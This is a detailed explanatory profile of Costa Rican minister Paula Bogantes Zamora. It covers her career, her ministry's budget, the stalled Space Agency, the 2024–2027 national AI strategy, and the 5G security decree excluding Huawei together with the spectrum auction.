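# Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's Minister of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications

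## Her career and the ministry she runs

Paula Bogantes Zamora has been Costa Rica's Minister of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications since February 2023, when President Rodrigo Chaves appointed her. His successor, Laura Fernández, kept her in the post when forming a new cabinet in May 2026. The ministry, known by its Spanish initials as MICITT, has about 200 staff and is responsible for research policy, cybersecurity, digital government, artificial intelligence, and the radio frequencies that phone companies and broadcasters use. Before becoming minister, Bogantes worked on trade policy and on persuading foreign companies to open in Costa Rica.

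### Investment promotion and trade

Her training is in business. *Paula Bogantes Zamora*, a profile from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists a bachelor's degree in business administration from the Universidad Internacional de las Américas and a master's from LEAD University, where she studied international trade and markets. She also specialised in organisational leadership at Georgetown University. The profile dates from her time as minister and describes her as studying for a diploma in digital transformation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OECD's *Paula Bogantes*, which dates from her previous job, also describes her as studying for it. A later, shorter OECD profile, *Paula Bogantes Zamora*, omits the diploma. None of the three records her finishing it.

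Before entering government, Bogantes worked at the Costa Rican Coalition for Development Initiatives (CINDE), an investment promotion agency. She managed its digital technologies sector and its advanced manufacturing and clean technologies sector, and worked on strategies for cloud computing, cybersecurity, aerospace, cars and medical devices. Investment promotion agencies identify companies that might expand abroad, make the case for their country, and help those that come with sites, permits and hiring. In a 2024 letter to the legislature, which appears in Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Dictamen afirmativo de minoría* (2025), CINDE said that rival countries offer ever larger tax breaks and subsidies, while Costa Rica competes on skilled people, stable institutions and legal certainty. The results of Bogantes's work are hard to determine because the official profiles don't give the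 dates of her time at CINDE, investment totals, or the name of any company she helped to bring in.

As a consultant, Bogantes advised the Inter-American Development Bank, the main development lender in Latin America, on competitiveness, innovation and technology policy, and dealt with the ministry she would later run. She also had a part in plans for a national innovation agency and a public innovation laboratory. The OECD profile from her time as vice-minister says she helped in the "establishment" of the two bodies, while a later ITU biography says she contributed to a proposal for them. The ITU wording is safer to use because it claims less.

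Her first government post in the Chaves administration was Vice Minister of Foreign Trade. She also chaired the National Trade Facilitation Council, where public bodies and businesses work to reduce delays and paperwork at the border. Chaves took office in May 2022 and she left the trade ministry on 1 February 2023, so she spent at most nine months there. Here too, the biographies list her titles without describing her work.

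### Appointment and retention

At a press conference on 1 February 2023, Chaves announced that Carlos Alvarado Briceño (not Carlos Alvarado Quesada, who was president until 2022) was leaving the ministry and that Bogantes would replace him. The journalist Juan Diego Córdoba González reported that Chaves had first asked Alvarado for a letter of resignation. The trade publication Convergencia Latina described Bogantes as experienced in digital transformation, blockchain and cybersecurity. She took the oath on 6 February, according to the ministry's monthly bulletin, MICITT (2023). By the end of that month her staff had begun work on a national AI strategy.

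Chaves attributed the change to a lack of results. In QCostarica's *Rodrigo Chaves’ managerial style*, he described a 92-point matrix he used to personally track what each senior official had delivered and how fast. But he gave the same reason for removing the heads of the railway, the water utility and the rural development institute, and it does not show what Alvarado Briceño had failed to do. The analyst Vladimir de la Cruz saw the departures as a sign that Chaves, not his ministers, set the government's course.

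Turnover in the Chaves government was high. *Cambios en el gabinete Administración Chaves Robles* (2023), by the University of Costa Rica's Observatorio de la Política Nacional, counts 34 departures and moves among ministers, vice ministers and heads of state institutions by early July 2023. Two of the people who left worked under Bogantes, and both went within six weeks of her arrival. Her director of digital governance, Paula Brenes Ramírez, resigned on 24 February, and the vice minister of science, Jannixia Villalobos Vindas, lost her post on 14 March.

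Bogantes served to the end of Chaves's term and stayed on in the next government. Fernández, a former minister under Chaves, won the February 2026 election on a promise of continuity. On 5 May, three days before taking office, she presented a cabinet in which Bogantes kept her portfolio, as QCostarica's *President Rodrigo Chaves will continue in the new government of Costa Rica* reported. Five other ministers also kept their posts. Chaves returned as both minister of the presidency and minister of finance, with responsibility for coordinating economic policy, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica’s Laura Fernández Names Rodrigo Chaves Minister of Presidency*. The reappointment shows that Bogantes had kept the confidence of the Chaves camp, but because so many people stayed on, it is weaker evidence of what Fernández thought of her record.

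### What the minister decides

The ministry dates from 1990 and at first covered only science and technology, with telecommunications added later. It now has two vice ministries, one for science, technology and innovation and one for telecommunications. Cybersecurity and digital governance are separate from both and report directly to the minister.

Her role in science is mostly to coordinate. She writes national science policy and the national science plan, but by law she can only suggest what percentage other public institutions should spend on research, in coordination with the ministers responsible for them. Much of the grant money goes through a separate body, the Promotora Costarricense de Innovación e Investigación.

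The ministry can change who does business in Costa Rica through its role in telecommunications. Mobile networks, radio and television all use spectrum, a range of radio frequencies. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who may use which band. The state does this by granting concessions, which are time-limited rights to use part of the spectrum.

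The government and the telecommunications regulator, SUTEL, share control over spectrum concessions. The ministry first asks SUTEL to study whether the market needs more spectrum and whether an award is feasible. If the study supports an award, the government instructs SUTEL to hold a tender. SUTEL then assesses the bids and recommends an award. The president and the responsible minister, who together make up the Executive Branch under Costa Rican law, make the final decision. For the country's 5G auction, the ministry requested the study in January 2023, before Bogantes arrived, and SUTEL delivered it on 24 February.

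Under Law 8660, which MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026* quotes at length, the minister may approve or reject SUTEL's technical opinion on the award, extension, transfer or withdrawal of a concession. If the government departs from that opinion, it has to justify itself on grounds of public order or national interest. SUTEL's view is therefore the default, and a losing company can challenge the written justification for an override in court. The *Memoria*, the ministry's annual report, misprints the minister's surname as Zúñiga.

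The Costa Rican Electricity Institute (ICE) is a state company that sells electricity and, under the brand Kölbi, mobile service. Bogantes therefore sets policy for a market in which the state owns one of the competitors. She does not manage ICE, which has its own executive president, Marco Acuña, whom Fernández also kept on.

The Comptroller General and the courts check the ministry, as they do the rest of the government. The Comptroller General audits public money on behalf of the legislature and hears bidders' appeals in large public tenders. Judges can annul the ministry's decisions, or suspend them with an injunction (*medida cautelar*) until they have decided the case. At the end of 2025 the ministry was a party to 24 lawsuits. Ten were employment disputes, and three were applications for injunctions that private parties had filed against it that year. In two older cases, from 2018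 and 2019, the ministry is suing to undo acts and contracts that granted the use of frequencies. Taking spectrum back can evidently require years of litigation, even for the authority that oversees it.

The money is modest. The 2026 budget law, La Gaceta's *Ley de Presupuesto Ordinario y Extraordinario de la República* (2025), gives the ministry 10.28 billion colones, or about 22 million US dollars at the exchange rate of March 2026. Science takes 72% of it and telecommunications 28%. Most of the total is spoken for before the minister makes any choice:

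| Ministry budget, millions of colones | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 4,917 | 5,488 | 5,687 |
| Current transfers, mostly to other bodies | 2,078 | 2,165 | 2,162 |
| Services and supplies | 1,606 | 1,565 | 2,199 |
| Equipment and other durable goods | 2,187 | 994 | 235 |
| Total | 10,788 | 10,213 | 10,283 |

After salaries and transfers, the ministry has about 2.4 billion colones (5 million dollars) left for 2026. Its equipment budget has fallen by almost 90 percent in two years.

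The ministry is short of money, but it has also left some unspent. Its innovation and training programme, PINN, which is not included in the figures above, pays out benefits under contract. In 2025 PINN had 2,137 million colones available for capital transfers and spent 33 million, less than 2%. In 2024 it spent 146 million out of 2,283 million. The ministry spent a much larger share of its core budget, 88% of the available money in 2024 and 95% in 2025.

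The ministry had 215 approved posts in 2025, 27 of them new, and 23 were vacant at the end of the year. Eighteen of the vacancies were for professionals and assistants in telecommunications, the part of the ministry that handles concessions.

### The Space Agency

Along with the ministry, Bogantes took over as chair of the board of the Costa Rican Space Agency, which existed in law but hardly in practice. La Gaceta's *Ley 9960* (2021) had created the agency, the first of its kind in Central America, as a public body outside the central state, with its own assets and technical autonomy but subject to the ministry's directives. President Alvarado Quesada signed the law in March 2021, although he had warned after the vote that the state could not pay for the agency, as QCostarica's *There is no money to start the Costa Rican Space Agency* reported. The ministry advertised that summer for an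 executive director, with a deadline of 4 August 2021. More than a year later, the agency had still not started operating, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica’s Space Agency Awaits Green Light* (2022).

On 8 March 2023, a month into the job, Bogantes set out her aims in a Tico Times interview, *Science & Tech Minister Paula Bogantes Zamora’s Vision for Costa Rica’s Space Agency*. She wanted better specialised education, an overhaul of research processes, and a role for the Costa Ricans already working in the field. She said the space agency had to actively generate and support engineering projects and be a point of contact for universities and industry. She answered "Definitely" when asked whether it should seek a cooperation agreement with the European Space Agency, as Mexico, Chile and Argentina had done.

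She was more guarded about two offers from the United States. In one, NASA had proposed an agreement that would have opened internships at its centres to Costa Ricans, but Costa Rica had not signed it. Bogantes said the ministry had reviewed the offer but could not support it because of problems with its legal and financial framework, and she pointed readers to other scholarships and exchanges. The space systems laboratory at the Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public university, firmly defended Costa Rica's space agency and disagreed with the ministry's views on space, but it supported the legal part of her explanation, telling legislators in October 2024 that the ministry's legal remit prevented the ministry from accepting NASA's offer. The laboratory saw this as a reason to get the Costa Rican agency running, since that agency could act as NASA's counterpart.

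The other offer was to join the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for peaceful civil exploration of the Moon, Mars and other bodies. By then, 23 countries had signed them. Bogantes said that the Foreign Ministry was reviewing the text and that the Space Agency would apply it if Costa Rica joined. In October 2024, the laboratory was still complaining that Costa Rica had not signed various agreements on outer space, though it did not name them.

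The agency never started operating. In November 2023 the foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, wrote to legislators that its board had not met since January, which means it had not met once since Bogantes became its head. He asked for a meeting as soon as possible to consider a low-cost work plan for 2024 and 2025. His letter, which appears in Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Dictamen negativo de mayoría* (2025), also mentions a practical problem with the delay, because under a 2022 decree the agency certifies the data for any space object that someone wants to register in Costa Rica.

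André was replying to a bill to abolish the agency. That bill failed in June 2024, and the deputy Cynthia Córdoba Serrano introduced an identical one the same month. This time Bogantes's ministry gave its opinion, in a letter of 31 October. It argued that nobody had been able to carry out the 2021 law because without a budget there could be no executive director, and without a director nobody could perform the agency's functions or look for other income. The deputies who favoured abolition went further and described the ministry as emphatic that repeal was the better course. A week after the letter, the Foreign Ministry gave the legislature the opposite advice, repeating that it wanted the law reformed and the agency kept.

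The case for abolishing the agency was mainly financial. The Finance Ministry found no adequate source of income in the law, which relied partly on surpluses that other institutions might not have, and feared that the national budget would have to fund the agency. The Comptroller General had objected as early as 2020 that nobody had produced a technical study showing the agency to be viable. Supporters replied that these were arguments for fixing the law. The university laboratory thought that five people or fewer could run the agency. The earlier repeal bill put the start-up cost at 13 billion colones, which is more than the ministry's entire annual budget, and André noted that no study supported the figure.

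Bogantes inherited the funding defect, so the failure is not hers alone. But the Finance Ministry also reported that the agency had never begun any budget procedure. Its lack of staff would normally explain that, but it did have a board, which the minister chaired. The low-cost plan that André wanted to discuss was at least a way to test whether the agency could do something useful with very little money.

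On 9 April 2025 the legislature's legal affairs committee voted four to three against abolishing the Space Agency and, in the same session, approved a bill to reform it. The three deputies who lost the vote still recommended repeal to the full Assembly. No money has since reached the agency through the ministry. MICITT's 2023 to 2026 list of the transfers it makes by law to other bodies includes the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Academy of Sciences, but not the Space Agency.

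## The national AI strategy and her statements on AI

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2027 (ENIA) is Costa Rica's plan for using, developing and governing AI. Bogantes's ministry wrote and coordinates it, but other ministries, state companies and local governments are responsible for much of the work. The strategy is a policy document, not a law.

### How the ministry wrote it

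MICITT dates the start of work on the strategy to 27 February 2023, three weeks after Bogantes took office. At an event that day, the ministry signed a letter of commitment with UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The two agreed to develop a national AI policy, hold workshops and identify AI projects, according to The Tico Times' *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement*. They would work from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states had adopted (Bustillos, Murillo and colleagues, 2024). The Health Ministry, the Inter-American Development Bank and the National Center for High Technology also took part. Bogantes said she wanted Costa Rica to join a network of the first countries to apply the recommendation.

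Some of the groundwork for the strategy preceded her appointment. In the second half of 2022, the ministry and the Inter-American Development Bank studied Costa Rica's strengths and weaknesses in AI and checked the findings at two workshops. MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), the consultation draft of 12 March 2024, presents the results. They include a Comptroller General's index in which only 13 of 267 public institutions reached a high level of digital maturity. The ministry also wrote that the data protection law lacked the sanctions needed to address misuse of personal data. Its account of AI's benefits relied partly on a 2019 study by Microsoft, which sells AI, estimating that the technology could raise Costa Rica's annual growth from 3.5% to between 5.6% and 7.8%.

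The government had planned to present the strategy in August 2023, but the workshops to validate it took place only in late January and early February 2024. The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, supported the workshops. About 100 people from government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations took part. They asked for clear and realistic lines of action, an adequate budget and trained staff, and they thought the data protection agency needed more technical capacity. Some said the region had little capacity to host AI models and mostly used models built by others.

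A further version is dated 23 August 2024. MICITT published the final Spanish text on 24 October 2024, under the same title as the draft and 14 months after the original deadline, and its English translation in February 2025. The credits list Bogantes, who was politically responsible for the text, and her vice minister for science, Orlando Vega Quesada, as general directors. They name Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, the ministry's director of research, development and innovation, as the writer.

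### What changed after the draft

The clearest change was to the definition of AI. The March draft described AI as a set of technologies that let machines imitate human intelligence. The final version uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system is a machine that works out from its input what to produce, such as a prediction, a text or a decision, and whose output can affect the physical or digital world. This is a better basis for rules because an official can examine a system's inputs and outputs without having to decide whether it imitates human intelligence.

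The ministry also dropped a plan to share control of the strategy. The draft provided for an executive committee with one representative each from the ministry, business, universities, civil society and education. The ministry's delegate would chair it, and regional boards would involve local governments and companies. The final version instead puts the ministry's own research directorate in charge, which is simpler to run but gives outsiders no guaranteed seats. The ministry promises to "collaborate closely" with everyone else.

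One of the draft's four national priorities was to use AI to reduce the fiscal deficit. In the final text, the corresponding priority is to improve public services and decision-making. The draft also set a year for most expected results, while the final strategy leaves the dates to a separate action plan.

### Principles and levels of risk

The draft had six guiding principles. The final version has seven:

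- peace and human dignity
- human oversight
- transparency and explainability
- equity and non-discrimination
- accountability
- sustainability and well-being
- security, cybersecurity and information protection

Five more principles apply across all areas: gender, inclusion, data protection and intellectual property, research, and education.

Some of these principles are specific enough to test. The human oversight principle prohibits fully delegating a life-or-death decision to AI and requires a medical professional to approve any AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears it. The security principle requires that people be able to intervene in a system that behaves harmfully and, if necessary, safely deactivate it. The peace principle discourages the military use of AI, in keeping with Costa Rica's abolition of its army in 1948.

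The transparency principle goes furthest, giving people the right to know when they are interacting with AI and the right to decide that AI should not affect them. The second right would be hard to honour. A public agency that uses AI to detect tax fraud, for example, can't let each taxpayer opt out. The ministry doesn't explain how it would reconcile this right with its plans to use AI throughout the public administration.

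The final strategy also has a risk scheme, adapted from the European Union's AI Act, that sorts systems into four levels:

| Risk level | Examples | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass facial recognition for surveillance, social scoring, unauthorised weapons | Prohibition |
| High | Systems with significant effects on people in health, education or justice | Impact assessment before use, human oversight, outside audits |
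| Medium | Recommendation systems, tools for public administration | Transparency, periodic review by ethical and technical committees |
| Low | Spam filters, AI in video games | Basic security standards and monitoring |

The border between high and medium risk matters most, because only high-risk systems need an impact assessment and an outside audit, but it is unclear. Software that helps decide who receives a welfare payment counts as medium risk because it is a tool for public administration, yet it can change a family's life as much as a decision in a school or a court.

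The ministry lists 15 risks that AI poses for Costa Rica, including job losses, discrimination, cyberattacks, false content, mass surveillance, dependence on machines and the energy used to train models. The English version cites "Author, 2022", evidently a placeholder, as the source for the risk to employment. The list does not include loss of human control over advanced AI or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Its entry on autonomous decision-making concerns ethical dilemmas in fields such as healthcare.

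The strategy makes the ministry's Cybersecurity Directorate responsible for responding to AI incidents of all kinds, including failures in autonomous decisions and tampering with algorithms, and calls for new forensic tools and specialised training. The National Agency for Digital Government would lead AI projects in the public sector and assess their risks.

### The regulation bill

The ministry planned to apply the risk scheme through the action plan and a code of digital standards it had issued by decree. A bill before the legislature, file 23.771, would regulate AI. It received a favourable committee report in September 2024, a month before the strategy came out. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public university, objected to the bill on grounds of university autonomy.

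The European model that the ministry adapted is disputed elsewhere in Latin America. In August 2026 Chile's government was preparing to rewrite an AI bill that its predecessor had based on European law. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the older bill incongruent and preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore because she thought it encouraged investment and innovation. Costa Rica faces the same choice, since its strategy promises both to protect rights with prohibitions and audits and to attract foreign investment.

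### The seven axes and the action plan

The strategy has seven areas of work, which the ministry calls axes. The first is ethical, safe and responsible AI. The second aims to spread AI beyond the Greater Metropolitan Area around San José, with innovation laboratories and help for small companies. The third covers research and its funding. The fourth covers the use of AI in government, from document handling to personalised services.

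The fifth axis is training. The ministry cites a 2021 study by PROCOMER, the export promotion agency, which found that 35% of information and communications technology companies offered AI among their services but only 1% specialised in it. The sixth axis covers fibre-optic networks, 5G and data centres, and the seventh covers international leadership. The March draft had no axis for international leadership but had one for data security and privacy, topics that the final version spreads across its other parts.

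MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024–2027* (August 2025), a revision of the ministry's March edition, sets targets for the strategy's axes. For each commitment it gives a baseline, an indicator, a target and the body responsible. It has no column for cost, a serious omission for a ministry with so little money left after salaries and transfers.

Three commitments under the first axis show how the targets work. One is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test new technology under a regulator's supervision. The March 2024 draft included a commitment to have a sandbox in permanent operation by the end of that year. The action plan still lists a working sandbox as the expected result, but the indicator is only a "management model" for one. The ministry's research directorate is responsible for it. The baseline is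 zero and the target is one completed model in 2025, with no target for 2026 or 2027. The ministry could therefore meet its target without any company testing technology in a sandbox.

A second commitment is to check whether those who develop and use AI follow ethical and technical standards. The research directorate is again responsible and again starts from zero. Its timetable is tight, because it has to design a method and evaluate ten institutions in 2026, then evaluate ten more in 2027. This is more demanding than the sandbox target because it requires examining actual institutions, but the indicator counts each evaluation whether or not the institution passes.

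The third concerns data governance, meaning the rules on who may use an institution's data and for what purpose, and on who checks the data's quality. The research directorate is to publish instructions in 2026. Five institutions should then publish their own manuals that year and five more in 2027, again from a baseline of zero. Ten manuals would be a modest result, since the Comptroller General's index covers 267 institutions.

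Other bodies' targets vary widely. The Health Ministry was to adopt an ethical and regulatory framework for AI software in clinical diagnosis in 2025, which could directly affect patients. ICE, the state electricity and mobile company, has until 2027 to write a policy on responsible AI. The Finance Ministry's target is to take part in 90 activities a year on drafting the ethical framework and another 90 on data guidelines.

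Some targets in the second axis are closer to results people would notice. The rural development institute plans to give 7,000 families devices and AI tools for tracing cattle and to help 69 small rice producers. The municipal development institute plans to train 90 local governments to use AI and to support three pilot projects in public services.

By late 2026, the ministry had completed the strategy, its translation and at least two editions of the action plan. The sandbox model, the clinical framework, a proposal for research incentives and a list of regional support services were among the first substantive commitments, all due in 2025. The action plan gives targets for these but no results, so it doesn't show whether the responsible bodies met them. The ministry promised to track this through an annual report on progress and obstacles, and an evaluation every two years of the strategy's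 impact and spending. Counting from publication, the first evaluation was due in October 2026.

### Work abroad

Costa Rica is a small market for AI and has no large developer of its own, so it is more likely to influence the technology through international rules than through its own. The strategy lists the forums where the country wants to do this: the OECD's working group on AI governance, the Global Partnership on AI, the Hiroshima AI Process begun by the G7, and a Central American project for a regional strategy. Costa Rica's international work also includes an OECD toolkit for countries applying the organisation's AI principles and a regional dialogue with the Inter-American Development Bank.

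Costa Rica's UN ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and her Spanish counterpart led the negotiations on the 2025 General Assembly resolution that created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Governments discuss policy in the Dialogue, and the panel assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in early July 2026, with representatives of more than 100 countries. Bogantes's known contribution is as an advocate, in an article she co-wrote after that meeting.

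### Her statements on AI

At the launch event in February 2023, Bogantes said that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "great challenges", which she did not specify. She said AI was helping people solve problems "in a more informed and fair way" and that the country should deal with the challenges proactively and ethically. Her claim about fairness was optimistic, since her ministry's strategy later listed bias and discrimination among AI's risks.

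Her October 2024 foreword to the strategy is more specific about remedies, though it still describes the risks in general terms, as "ethical, social, and technical challenges". She names transparency, equity, human oversight and data protection as the strategy's foundations, and promises a "roadmap" that guarantees the use of AI for social well-being and reduces inequality. She also promotes Costa Rica, describing AI as a historic opportunity and saying she wants the country to be a regional leader in adopting and creating advanced technology. This is close to her earlier work in investment promotion.

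In 2026 Bogantes Zamora spoke about AI mainly as a matter of state capacity. She and Pablo Salazar, the UN's resident coordinator in Costa Rica, set out the country's approach in *Gobernar la IA para acelerar el desarrollo sostenible*, a presentation for a forum of the UN's economic commission for Latin America. On the opening slide, she says that AI is "strategic infrastructure" and that governing it begins with modernising the state. The reasoning is that a government with incompatible systems and poor data can neither use AI well nor supervise others who use it. They also describe the strategy as a policy for the whole state, not just one ministry, and call for international partnerships in place of one-sided aid.

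This is a sound argument about public administration, and the Comptroller General's finding that few institutions are digitally mature supports it. It applies less to dangers that start outside the country, because better government databases would not stop a foreign company from releasing a model that helps people attack computer networks.

In September 2026, Bogantes addressed the dangers of AI in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*, an opinion article in the newspaper La Nación. She wrote it with Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that works with partners around the world on the social effects of AI. They begin by writing that several of the industry's leading chief executives have publicly called for slower AI development, citing risks that range from loss of control to cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Finlay had argued in a separate article, *AI Will Affect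 Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, that the UN is imperfect but that no other body has its international reach.

The two authors attribute the warnings of catastrophic risk to the executives and use them as a reason for governments to act. They don't give their own estimate of how likely such outcomes are, but this is still a clear change from Bogantes's earlier statements, which mention no danger on this scale. The strategy she signed two years before lists 15 risks, including only one of the three, cyberattacks.

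Their proposals are for international institutions. They argue that scientists who study AI risks and diplomats who negotiate over them work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want to connect the science to public policy and establish a common baseline for safety. Connecting science to policy follows from the UN's new design, in which one body gathers evidence and the other brings governments together. A common baseline is harder to achieve because it only helps if the countries where companies build the most advanced models accept it, and Costa Rica has little leverage over those countries.

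## The 5G security decree and the spectrum auction

On 31 August 2023, almost seven months after Bogantes took office, the government published security rules for 5G mobile networks. The rules exclude the Chinese company Huawei as a supplier. They led to a long court fight that delayed mainly ICE, the state operator. In January 2025 SUTEL auctioned frequencies for 5G, and the two private mobile operators, Claro and Liberty, bought most of what it sold.

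### The decree and the Budapest test

La Gaceta's *Gaceta N° 160* (2023) lists the rules as Executive Decree 44196-MSP-MICITT. They cover mobile services that use 5G "and higher", and mainly limit where phone companies can buy equipment. A supplier's home country must have signed the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, or be in the process of joining it, according to Radio América's *Huawei acude a Sala Constitucional ante exclusión de contratos 5G*. China has done neither, so Huawei cannot qualify however secure its equipment is. RCR Wireless News' *Costa Rican court suspends exclusion of Huawei as a 5G provider* named South Korea, Russia and Brazil as other excluded countries, but this list can change as countries apply to join.

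Huawei sells equipment to phone companies and was not going to bid for spectrum itself. The decree therefore hurt it through its customers' purchases, above all ICE's tender for its 5G network.

In August, the ministry gave SUTEL ten days to comment, in confidence, on the draft. SUTEL (2023) replied to Bogantes on 17 August, and its competition staff wrote a separate opinion the same day. The government published the decree two weeks later. The industry chamber INFOCOM sent Bogantes its own observations, *Consideraciones acerca del “Reglamento sobre medidas de Ciberseguridad* (2023), on 26 September, almost four weeks after the decree was published.

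The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Excludes China from 5G Tech Bidders* reported that President Chaves called the Budapest Convention "the clearest standard" because a country either belongs to it or doesn't. This has the advantage that officials can apply the test without judging anyone's software. But the treaty harmonises criminal laws and helps countries investigate cybercrime together, and it sets no standard for network equipment. Chaves worried specifically that China obliges its companies to hand over whatever information the state requires. A country could join the convention and still have a law like that, so membership is at best indirect evidence that a supplier is safe.

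Bogantes defended the decree as protecting people's privacy and data. At a press conference covered by The Costa Rica News, she linked it to the national emergency that followed the 2022 ransomware attacks and said the ministry had since concentrated on preventing further attacks. In October 2023 her vice minister for telecommunications, Hubert Vargas, called China "a totalitarian government" and said its laws let it intervene in Chinese 5G suppliers.

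The United States also wanted Huawei out. Chaves issued the decree soon after a visit by Laura Richardson, a US Army general who had questioned Chinese investment in Latin American infrastructure, though the timing doesn't prove that Washington asked for it. Chaves said Costa Rica would not be "caught in the middle" of a fight between the big powers. In February 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, visited and called the country a "model" for keeping Huawei out, according to *Costa Rica rejects Huawei’s lawsuit, citing national security concerns* (2025), a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFA.

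### The objections

China's embassy said that excluding companies by country violated market rules and fair competition and would damage Chinese firms' confidence in Costa Rica. It also said the decree contradicted agreements between the two countries, according to Centroamérica360's *China presiona a Costa Rica para incluir a sus empresas*. Huawei also complained of unequal treatment. The ministry answered that the decree was neither discriminatory nor contrary to any treaty. The written test is the same for every country, which supports the ministry's answer. But Bogantes had described Chinese vendors as a threat to the new network, which makes it harder to present the test as neutral.

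Some legislators worried about trade. Montserrat Ruiz said the country could not risk relations it had built over decades, and she and others demanded an explanation from Bogantes and the foreign minister within eight days. Chaves answered that Costa Rica had a sovereign right to protect its citizens and infrastructure.

The Internal Workers' Front (FIT), an organisation of ICE employees, and the deputy Vanessa de Paul Castro Mora argued that the decree could hurt ICE's workers and free competition. A court found no evidence of financial harm to ICE, and Bogantes took this to confirm that the decree did no economic damage to users or operators. But Convergencialatina's *ICE declares 5G infrastructure bidding process null and void* (2025) later reported that the exclusion had significantly increased the cost of the network. Some extra cost is likely, because a tender with one fewer large supplier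 has less price competition, but the amount is unclear.

Bogantes blamed the lawsuits, not the decree, for the delay to ICE's network. She summed up Huawei's attitude as "if it's not with me, it's with nobody".

ICE's management sided with the ministry rather than the workers' front. ICE, the ministry and pro-government deputies asked anti-corruption prosecutors to investigate Huawei's representative in Costa Rica and others for alleged fraud, bribery and influence peddling. Chaves said in December 2024 that the representative had colluded with former ICE officials to rig contracts. These are accusations, and even a conviction would not settle whether the decree is lawful.

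### The court cases

Huawei first filed an *amparo*, a constitutional action to protect individual rights, against ICE rather than against those who issued the decree. The Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court rejected it in January 2024, as Centroamérica360's *Sala de lo Constitucional de Costa Rica rechaza recurso de empresa china* reported. The judges wrote that it was not their role to examine whether ICE had limited participation with technically unjustified requirements, and they referred such complaints to the ordinary courts.

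Months later, Chaves and Bogantes presented this ruling as an endorsement of the decree. Centroamérica360 then reported that the Chamber had found the decree constitutional, non-discriminatory and technologically neutral. The passage the outlet had quoted in January is much narrower, since it leaves the technical requirements for another court to judge.

The opponents had their one clear success in February 2024, when a court suspended the decree at FIT's request and barred any award of a contract for 5G equipment or software. The order was to last only until the judge decided whether to grant an injunction, but seven months later the judge still hadn't decided. Bogantes complained that the order was stopping ICE from buying equipment, which put the state company at a disadvantage against its competitors.

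By then the administrative court, which hears challenges to government decisions, had refused Huawei an injunction, and it refused again in February 2025. According to the ministry, the court held that Huawei had not shown that the decree caused it real damage, and that the public interest in security came first.

The court refused an injunction but could still strike the decree down at the end of the case. Bogantes overstated the ruling when she said it confirmed the decree's legality "once again", and so did RFA when it reported that the court had rejected Huawei's lawsuit. According to Centroamérica360, Bogantes said that three other requests for injunctions and two constitutional challenges were pending.

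The administrative court also turned down FIT and Castro. This was probably another refusal of an injunction, because they had asked the court to suspend several articles of the decree. Centroamérica360, however, described it as the dismissal of a lawsuit and quoted the court as confirming the decree's "validity". Refusing an injunction would normally end the temporary suspension that went with the request. But FIT had more than one case, so it is uncertain which decision freed ICE to buy equipment, or when. No final ruling on whether the decree is lawful appears to have followed, in 2026 or before.

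By the end of May 2025, ICE, the state-owned phone company, had declared its US$125 million tender for 5G equipment void. Convergencialatina attributed the decision to a series of legal problems, including a constitutional challenge to the security decree, which the government had published almost two years earlier.

### Why the auction took two years

Centroamérica360 also blamed the court orders for holding up the spectrum auction. But the regulator's chronology in SUTEL's *Recomendación de adjudicación de la subasta de espectro* (2025), which starts with the government's decision of 24 April 2023 to hold a tender, attributes the delays to other causes.

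Costa Rican law requires public bodies to run tenders on a state purchasing platform, which SUTEL said could not handle a spectrum auction. The ministry and SUTEL asked the Finance Ministry for an exemption. The Finance Ministry refused in January 2024, then granted it on appeal on 1 February. By then SUTEL had no properly constituted council, and it remained without one until 26 April.

The ministry's wish to sell more spectrum also delayed the auction. In August 2023 it asked SUTEL to add the frequencies from 3625 to 3700 MHz, which ICE, its subsidiary RACSA and Liberty held. SUTEL suspended its timetable until the ministry had recovered them and the Finance Ministry had replied. The recovery took until December. Nobody bid for 70 of those 75 MHz anywhere in the country, and one company won the other five in 11 cantons (subdivisions of provinces).

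SUTEL published the tender on 31 July 2024. Claro, Liberty and ICE objected to its terms before the Comptroller General, and ICE objected again after the first round of changes. SUTEL amended the rules in September and October and took bids until 11 November, but ICE did not bid.

### The national phase

SUTEL split the auction into a national phase on 23 January 2025 and a regional phase the next day. In the first, Claro and Liberty were the only bidders and asked for exactly the same things. Each offered US$16,259,970 and agreed to install 1,552 "access infrastructure units", which are, roughly, sets of radio equipment that connect users to the network. Each company's package was as follows:

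| Band | Spectrum | Price (US$) | Price per MHz (US$) | Access units | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MHz | 20 MHz | 3,192,977 | 159,649 | 305 | Year 4 |
| 2300 MHz | 50 MHz | 3,064,350 | 61,287 | 293 | Year 2 |
| 3500 MHz | 100 MHz | 9,609,196 | 96,092 | 916 | Year 6 |
| 26 GHz | 400 MHz | 393,447 | 984 | 38 | Year 6 |
| Total | 570 MHz | 16,259,970 | 28,526 | 1,552 | |

Low frequencies such as 700 MHz carry less data, but they travel far and pass through walls well, so a few sites can cover a large rural area. Very high frequencies carry a lot of data over short distances. SUTEL's terms therefore require the companies to give users download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second at 700 MHz, 96 at 3500 MHz and 355 at 26 GHz.

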